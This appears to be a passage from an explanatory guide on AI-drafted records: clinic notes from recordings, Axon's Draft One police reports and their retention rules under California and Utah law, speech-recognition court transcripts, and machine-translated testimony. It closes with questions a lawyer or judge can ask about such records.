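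| What the clinic keeps | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The signed note, the consent, and who confirmed what and how | Medical record | Later readers can see what the review covered |
| The unedited draft | Restricted file, for a fixed period | It shows whether the software or the clinician wrote a disputed sentence |
| The software version and the date of deletion | Technical file | The clinic can trace errors to an update |
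| The results of the audio checks | Quality-improvement file | They show whether accuracy is changing |

Keeping the AI's draft is debatable, because in a lawsuit it could show that a clinician overlooked an obvious mistake. But the draft contains far less private material than the recording, and without it the clinic may blame the wrong party for an error. The clinic should agree with its lawyer on how long to keep the draft.

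The clinic shares each note with the patient promptly and says when the recording will be deleted, so that the patient can dispute the note while the recording still exists. Suppose the patient with back pain reads the note on day nine and objects that it leaves out the burning and the pain on touch. The clinic stops the deletion, and someone other than the treating clinician listens to the relevant part of the recording. If the patient is right, the treating clinician corrects the note and reconsiders the diagnosis. The clinic can also play that part to the patient, even if the patient has no legal right to a copy.

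If the patient objects on day 60, the clinic asks what the clinician remembers, what the clinician wrote down at the time, whether anyone else was in the room, and whether the patient made a recording. It also checks the unedited draft, though a detail missing from the draft may still have been spoken. The signed note can't settle the dispute because the patient is disputing its accuracy. If the evidence remains unclear, the clinic adds the patient's account to the record, dates it, and marks the original description as disputed.

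The clinic should also examine the patient again. Nobody can recover what the patient said two months ago, but the clinician can ask where the pain is, whether it burns and whether touch makes it worse. The clinic should then send the new findings to the physical therapist, who is still working from the old note.

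## Police reports, court transcripts and interpreted testimony

Police departments often keep the recording that a clinic would delete, but they may lose the AI's first draft. If a suspect "became aggressive" according to a police report, a defence lawyer with the body-camera footage can judge whether that description is fair. Without the first draft, she can't tell whether the officer or the software chose the phrase, and the officer may have to defend it under oath.

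### How Draft One turns audio into a report

The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The officer stops recording, and software uploads and transcribes the audio.
2. About five minutes later, the officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether police made an arrest.
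3. The software suggests details that the transcript lacks, and the officer can type or dictate notes.
4. A language model combines the transcript and the notes into a draft, with bracketed placeholders for missing information.
5. The officer edits the draft and signs a statement that it is accurate.

According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the model is a variant of ChatGPT and does not process the video. If a suspect silently raises his hands, the draft will leave that out unless someone describes it aloud. Axon therefore advises officers to narrate what they see. A deputy police chief in Portage, Michigan, said that narrating makes reports more accurate (Daily Press, *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports*, 2026).

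When officers narrate events aloud, their reports are probably more complete, but the audio becomes a weaker check on them. If an officer calls out "he's reaching for something", a reviewer can confirm from the transcript that the officer said it, but only the video might show whether the suspect reached for anything.

The officer's notes cause a bigger problem because Axon doesn't store them, and its log shows only whether the officer provided any. If a draft mentions a knife that nobody mentions on the recording, a reviewer can't tell whether the officer typed that detail or the software invented it. Departments can also let officers generate a draft from notes alone, with no recording.

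| Reader | What they can usually consult | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | Memory, the transcript, the recording | Permission to play the recording |
| Supervisor | The report and the recording | Any memory of the event |
| Prosecutor | The report and whatever evidence the police send | The first draft, the officer's notes |
| Defence lawyer | The client's memory and whatever the prosecution discloses | The first draft, the notes, footage nobody has disclosed |
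| Judge | Whatever the parties file or play in court | Often everything except the report, when deciding on a warrant |

The situation in the first row can arise from Axon's default settings. When a department creates a new type of user account, the defaults let those users read transcripts and generate drafts but not watch or listen to the footage. An officer with such an account could check a draft only against the software's transcript and the officer's own memory.

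### Absurd errors and plausible ones

An AI-written police report in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes Sergeant Keel explaining that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a film playing in the background. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," he said.

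The software failed to separate the television from the event. This wasn't a transcription error, since the film's dialogue was on the recording. The mistake did little harm because no reader would believe the result.

A September 2024 memo from prosecutors in King County, Washington, describes a more dangerous error. Draft One had wrongly placed an officer at a crime scene, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*. An extra officer wouldn't look odd in a police report, so a supervisor would need the footage, a duty log or the officer's own word to catch the mistake. The prosecutors' office decided not to accept narratives written with AI.

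Some of Draft One's safeguards catch absurd errors better than plausible ones, such as a mention of an officer who was never there. Departments can have the software plant absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", and block the report until the officer removes them. An officer can pass this test by skimming. Planting a wrong street name would test whether the officer had compared the draft with the recording or with memory, but it would be riskier because a planted error that the officer missed would look real. EFF found that Axon had told one department about a bug that let officers bypass its guardrails at least three times.

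Another optional setting requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Filling in placeholders and moving words around both count, so at the 10% setting, an officer with a 400-word draft could make the required 40 changes without checking any existing sentence. By default, Axon also blocks drafts for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest, but a department can lift both restrictions.

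The best evidence on quality comes from a May 2026 study by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, which SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) summarises. In the study, 92 experienced police supervisors assessed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with the AI tool Draft One, without being told which were which. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The AI-assisted reports also used longer words and were harder to read.

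These are ratings, not counts of errors found by comparing each report with its recording, and they cover only 20 AI-assisted reports. But the supervisors could identify those reports no better than chance, so a supervisor who wants to check AI-assisted reports more carefully needs them to be labeled.

The software's users have a better opinion of it. Daily Press describes a 2024 University of South Carolina study in which Draft One did not change how long reports took, and a 2025 follow-up in which patrol officers and supervisors saw improvements in both time and quality. Users may like a fluent draft and miss its mistakes, as the physicians in the messaging experiment did.

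### Where the first draft went

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on records requests to dozens of police agencies. The investigation found that the software did not save the AI's draft. The officer copied the text into a report, and the original disappeared when the officer closed the window. After that, the only way to find out which words came from the software was to ask the officer.

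EFF, which campaigns against AI-written police reports, argues that Axon designed its reporting product to avoid scrutiny. A statement from Axon supports part of that argument. In a recorded discussion, one of its product managers said the company didn't store drafts because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

EFF also found that some departments couldn't identify their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each report, so it could search for the words "Draft One". It found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. An auditor there could draw a random sample and compare each report with the footage.

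*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025) quotes a reply from Axon, which said that Draft One mirrored the normal way of writing police reports, in which departments have long kept only the final, approved version. Axon also pointed to a permanent log of each use of the software and a new way for departments to export usage reports.

An officer's own drafts all come from someone who was there and can be questioned, so they are a weak comparison for Draft One's first draft, which software writes. The officer's edits to that draft are the only evidence of what she noticed and corrected, and a log that the software was used doesn't preserve them.

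Axon's *FAQ* (2025), dated two weeks before EFF's report, describes a project in which a language model compares Draft One's drafts with the submitted reports and stores summaries of the changes, after removing personal details. Axon presents this as a way to learn how accurate Draft One is. But officers' edits reveal only the errors they noticed. If they miss a phantom officer in a draft, the comparison will count that sentence as correct.

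The product has changed since the investigation. Axon's guide, revised in May 2026, describes a setting for American agencies called "Retain original drafts", which Axon had announced for December 2025. It saves the draft as it was before the officer inserted it into the report, but none of the edited versions. The setting is off by default, so Axon's description of the product as keeping only final reports is now accurate for only some departments.

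A department that turns it on must also decide when to delete the drafts. One option deletes a draft once the department has deleted all the recordings behind it. If the department keeps reports longer than footage, a lawyer could end up with the report but neither the recording nor the first draft. Axon advises such departments not to use that option.

### What California and Utah require

Axon built the setting in response to new legislation. California's SB 524 took effect on January 1, 2026, and Utah's SB 180 on May 7, 2025. The table compares the text of the two laws, using AGORA's *California SB 524* and the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

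| | California SB 524 | Utah SB 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report names each AI program and states that AI wrote all or part of it | The report carries a disclaimer that it contains AI-generated content |
| Certification | The officer signs that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | The author certifies that they read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
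| First draft | The agency keeps it as long as the official report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | The agency records who used the AI and which footage it used, if any | No requirement |

In Utah, a later reader can tell that AI helped write a report and that someone vouched for it, but not which sentences the AI wrote. Neither state's certification requires the officer to replay the footage, so a signature doesn't show what the officer compared the report with. Axon's default statement is more informative on this point, because the officer signs that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection".

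California's law lets a reviewer do more, such as compare the AI's first draft with the final report. If the draft says "the man moved toward the officer" and the final report says "the man lunged at the officer", a defence lawyer who obtains both can see that someone strengthened the wording after the software wrote it, and can ask the officer why. She can then watch the footage identified in the audit trail and judge which verb describes it better.

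An AI's first draft can contain the officer's words in the computer's phrasing. If "lunged" appears in both that draft and the final report, for example, the word may have come from the officer's unsaved notes. EFF was therefore too optimistic when it wrote that keeping the first draft would let judges and lawyers readily see which portions the officer wrote and which the computer wrote.

The law also doesn't require a log of edits, so a reviewer can't tell whether the officer or a supervisor changed "moved" to "lunged", or when. KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) quotes Brian Marvel, president of a police union group, objecting that the original bill would have required agencies to keep every AI-generated, interim and final version. His group lobbied for the narrower law.

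SB 524 requires an agency to identify the footage but not to keep it. It also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, so a lawyer in court can't treat the AI's wording as the officer's earlier account, even if the officer read it and left it unchanged.

One version of the Utah Legislature's bill *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made agencies publish which safeguards they require, such as minimum editing or planted errors. This would tell a defence lawyer how the department's review was supposed to work, though not what happened in her client's case. Under the same bill, an agency's failure to comply wouldn't have prevented anyone from using the resulting evidence.

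Many states have no such rules. SmarterArticles reports that three Wyoming departments were testing AI for reports and evidence in August 2026, when no state law specifically required them to disclose its use or keep the original draft.

### Transcripts made by speech recognition

A court transcript has more authority than a police report because appeal judges usually rely on it as the account of what people said at trial. American federal law (section 753 of Title 28 of the US Code) allows courts to record sessions by shorthand, sound recording or another method. The court reporter, or another person the court designates, certifies the transcript, and courts then presume it is correct unless someone shows otherwise. Speech-recognition software can draft the transcript, but a person must still certify it.

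The value of that certificate depends on how the person produced or checked the transcript. A stenographer who sat in the courtroom heard the testimony. Someone who corrects a machine's transcript later may have replayed all of the audio or only the passages that looked wrong. If a witness said "I didn't see him" and the software wrote "I did see him", only someone who replays all of the audio is likely to catch the mistake.

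Replaying the audio seems to have worked well for medical dictation, but a doctor dictating alone is easier to transcribe than a courtroom where a lawyer interrupts a witness. The software must also work out who is speaking. If it attributes a lawyer's suggestion to the witness, the testimony will be wrong even if every word is right. A correct word can also mislead a reader who hasn't heard the speaker's tone on the recording. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" to show that he is listening, which a reader might take as agreement or even a confession.

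The recording needs to be kept until any appeal is over. Section 753 requires federal court clerks to keep the original notes or recordings for at least ten years. If the original record is in shorthand, there may be no official audio. If the parties disagree about what happened in the trial court, that court settles the question under Rule 10(e) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. If no transcript is available, the person appealing may prepare a statement under Rule 10(c) from the best available means, including memory.

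State courts and tribunals have their own rules, and some keep audio for much less time. A lawyer who suspects an error should therefore request the recording before arguing about the transcript. A second automated transcript could help locate the disputed passages, but a person should listen to the audio for them.

### When the judge has the recording but not the language

A judge who doesn't speak Pashto can't tell whether the English version of Pashto testimony is right, even with a recording of the original. A qualified interpreter can close this capability gap.

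Often nobody preserves the original words. The official transcript of an interpreted hearing normally contains only the English. The federal Court Interpreters Act allows a party to ask the judge to order a sound recording when an interpreter is used, and a party who may want to challenge the interpretation should ask for the recording before the witness speaks.

Police reports can have the same weakness. According to Axon's guide, Draft One supports only English, and officers who can translate should do so aloud so that the software can use their translation. The witness's account in the report is then the software's summary of the officer's translation. The camera also records the witness's own words, so an independent interpreter can check the report against them if the department keeps the footage.

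In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal case in Kansas, a state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The translation could be understood as "Can I find the car?" The judge was not persuaded that the driver had understood and consented, and excluded the drugs found in the search. The court could examine the exchange because it had a recording and professional interpreters to explain it.

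Translating the Spanish back into English would be a poor check. A program that had chosen the wrong Spanish verb for "search" might well turn it back into "search", which would hide the error. A different program could make the same mistake. An interpreter who hears the recording without seeing the machine's English gives much more independent evidence.

Federal Rule of Evidence 604 requires an interpreter to be qualified and to give an oath or affirmation to make a true translation. Software can't take an oath, so a court that relies on a machine translation needs a qualified person who has compared it with the original and can answer questions about it. Starting from a fluent English text makes that comparison harder, because the reviewer may read the meaning of the English into the original.

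These errors are especially harmful in asylum interviews, because officials often judge an applicant's credibility by comparing several accounts of the same events. Suppose an applicant said "I hid in the house", and a machine translated this as "we hid in the house". If she later testifies that she was alone, the official may conclude that she changed her story, because the translation error isn't visible in the English.

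In the European Union, the Asylum Procedure Regulation, which has applied since June 2026, requires authorities to make an audio recording of the personal interview. An applicant's lawyer can check the translation against the recording, but only if an interpreter listens to it. Retranslating a three-hour interview may be too expensive, so the lawyer could start with every passage behind an alleged contradiction, then add a few random ones to see whether the rest of the translation is reliable.

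### Questions for a judge or lawyer

Longeye, which sells AI investigation software to police, tells customers, "don't bring the chatbot to court". Its chief executive, Guillaume Delepine, says in Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) that they should use the chatbot to find the moment in the evidence that matters, and bring that to court instead. A lawyer or judge who must rely on an AI-written record can ask the following questions, starting with the recording, because someone may be about to delete it.

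1. Does a recording exist, who holds it, and when will they delete it? If the answer is soon, the first step is a request to preserve it.
2. Did AI write any part of this record? In a state without a disclosure law, the lawyer has to ask the agency directly.
3. Did the software use audio, video, an officer's notes or a combination, and did anyone keep the notes?
4. Does the first draft survive? Did the officer generate more than one, and which did the agency keep?
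5. Who changed the draft, and can anyone show when?
6. Did the person who certified the record replay the source, rely on memory or only read the text?
7. If the speaker used another language, do the original words survive, and has a qualified interpreter heard them without first reading the machine's version?
8. Which sentence would change the decision if it were wrong? The court should play that part of the recording or, if it is gone, question someone who was there.
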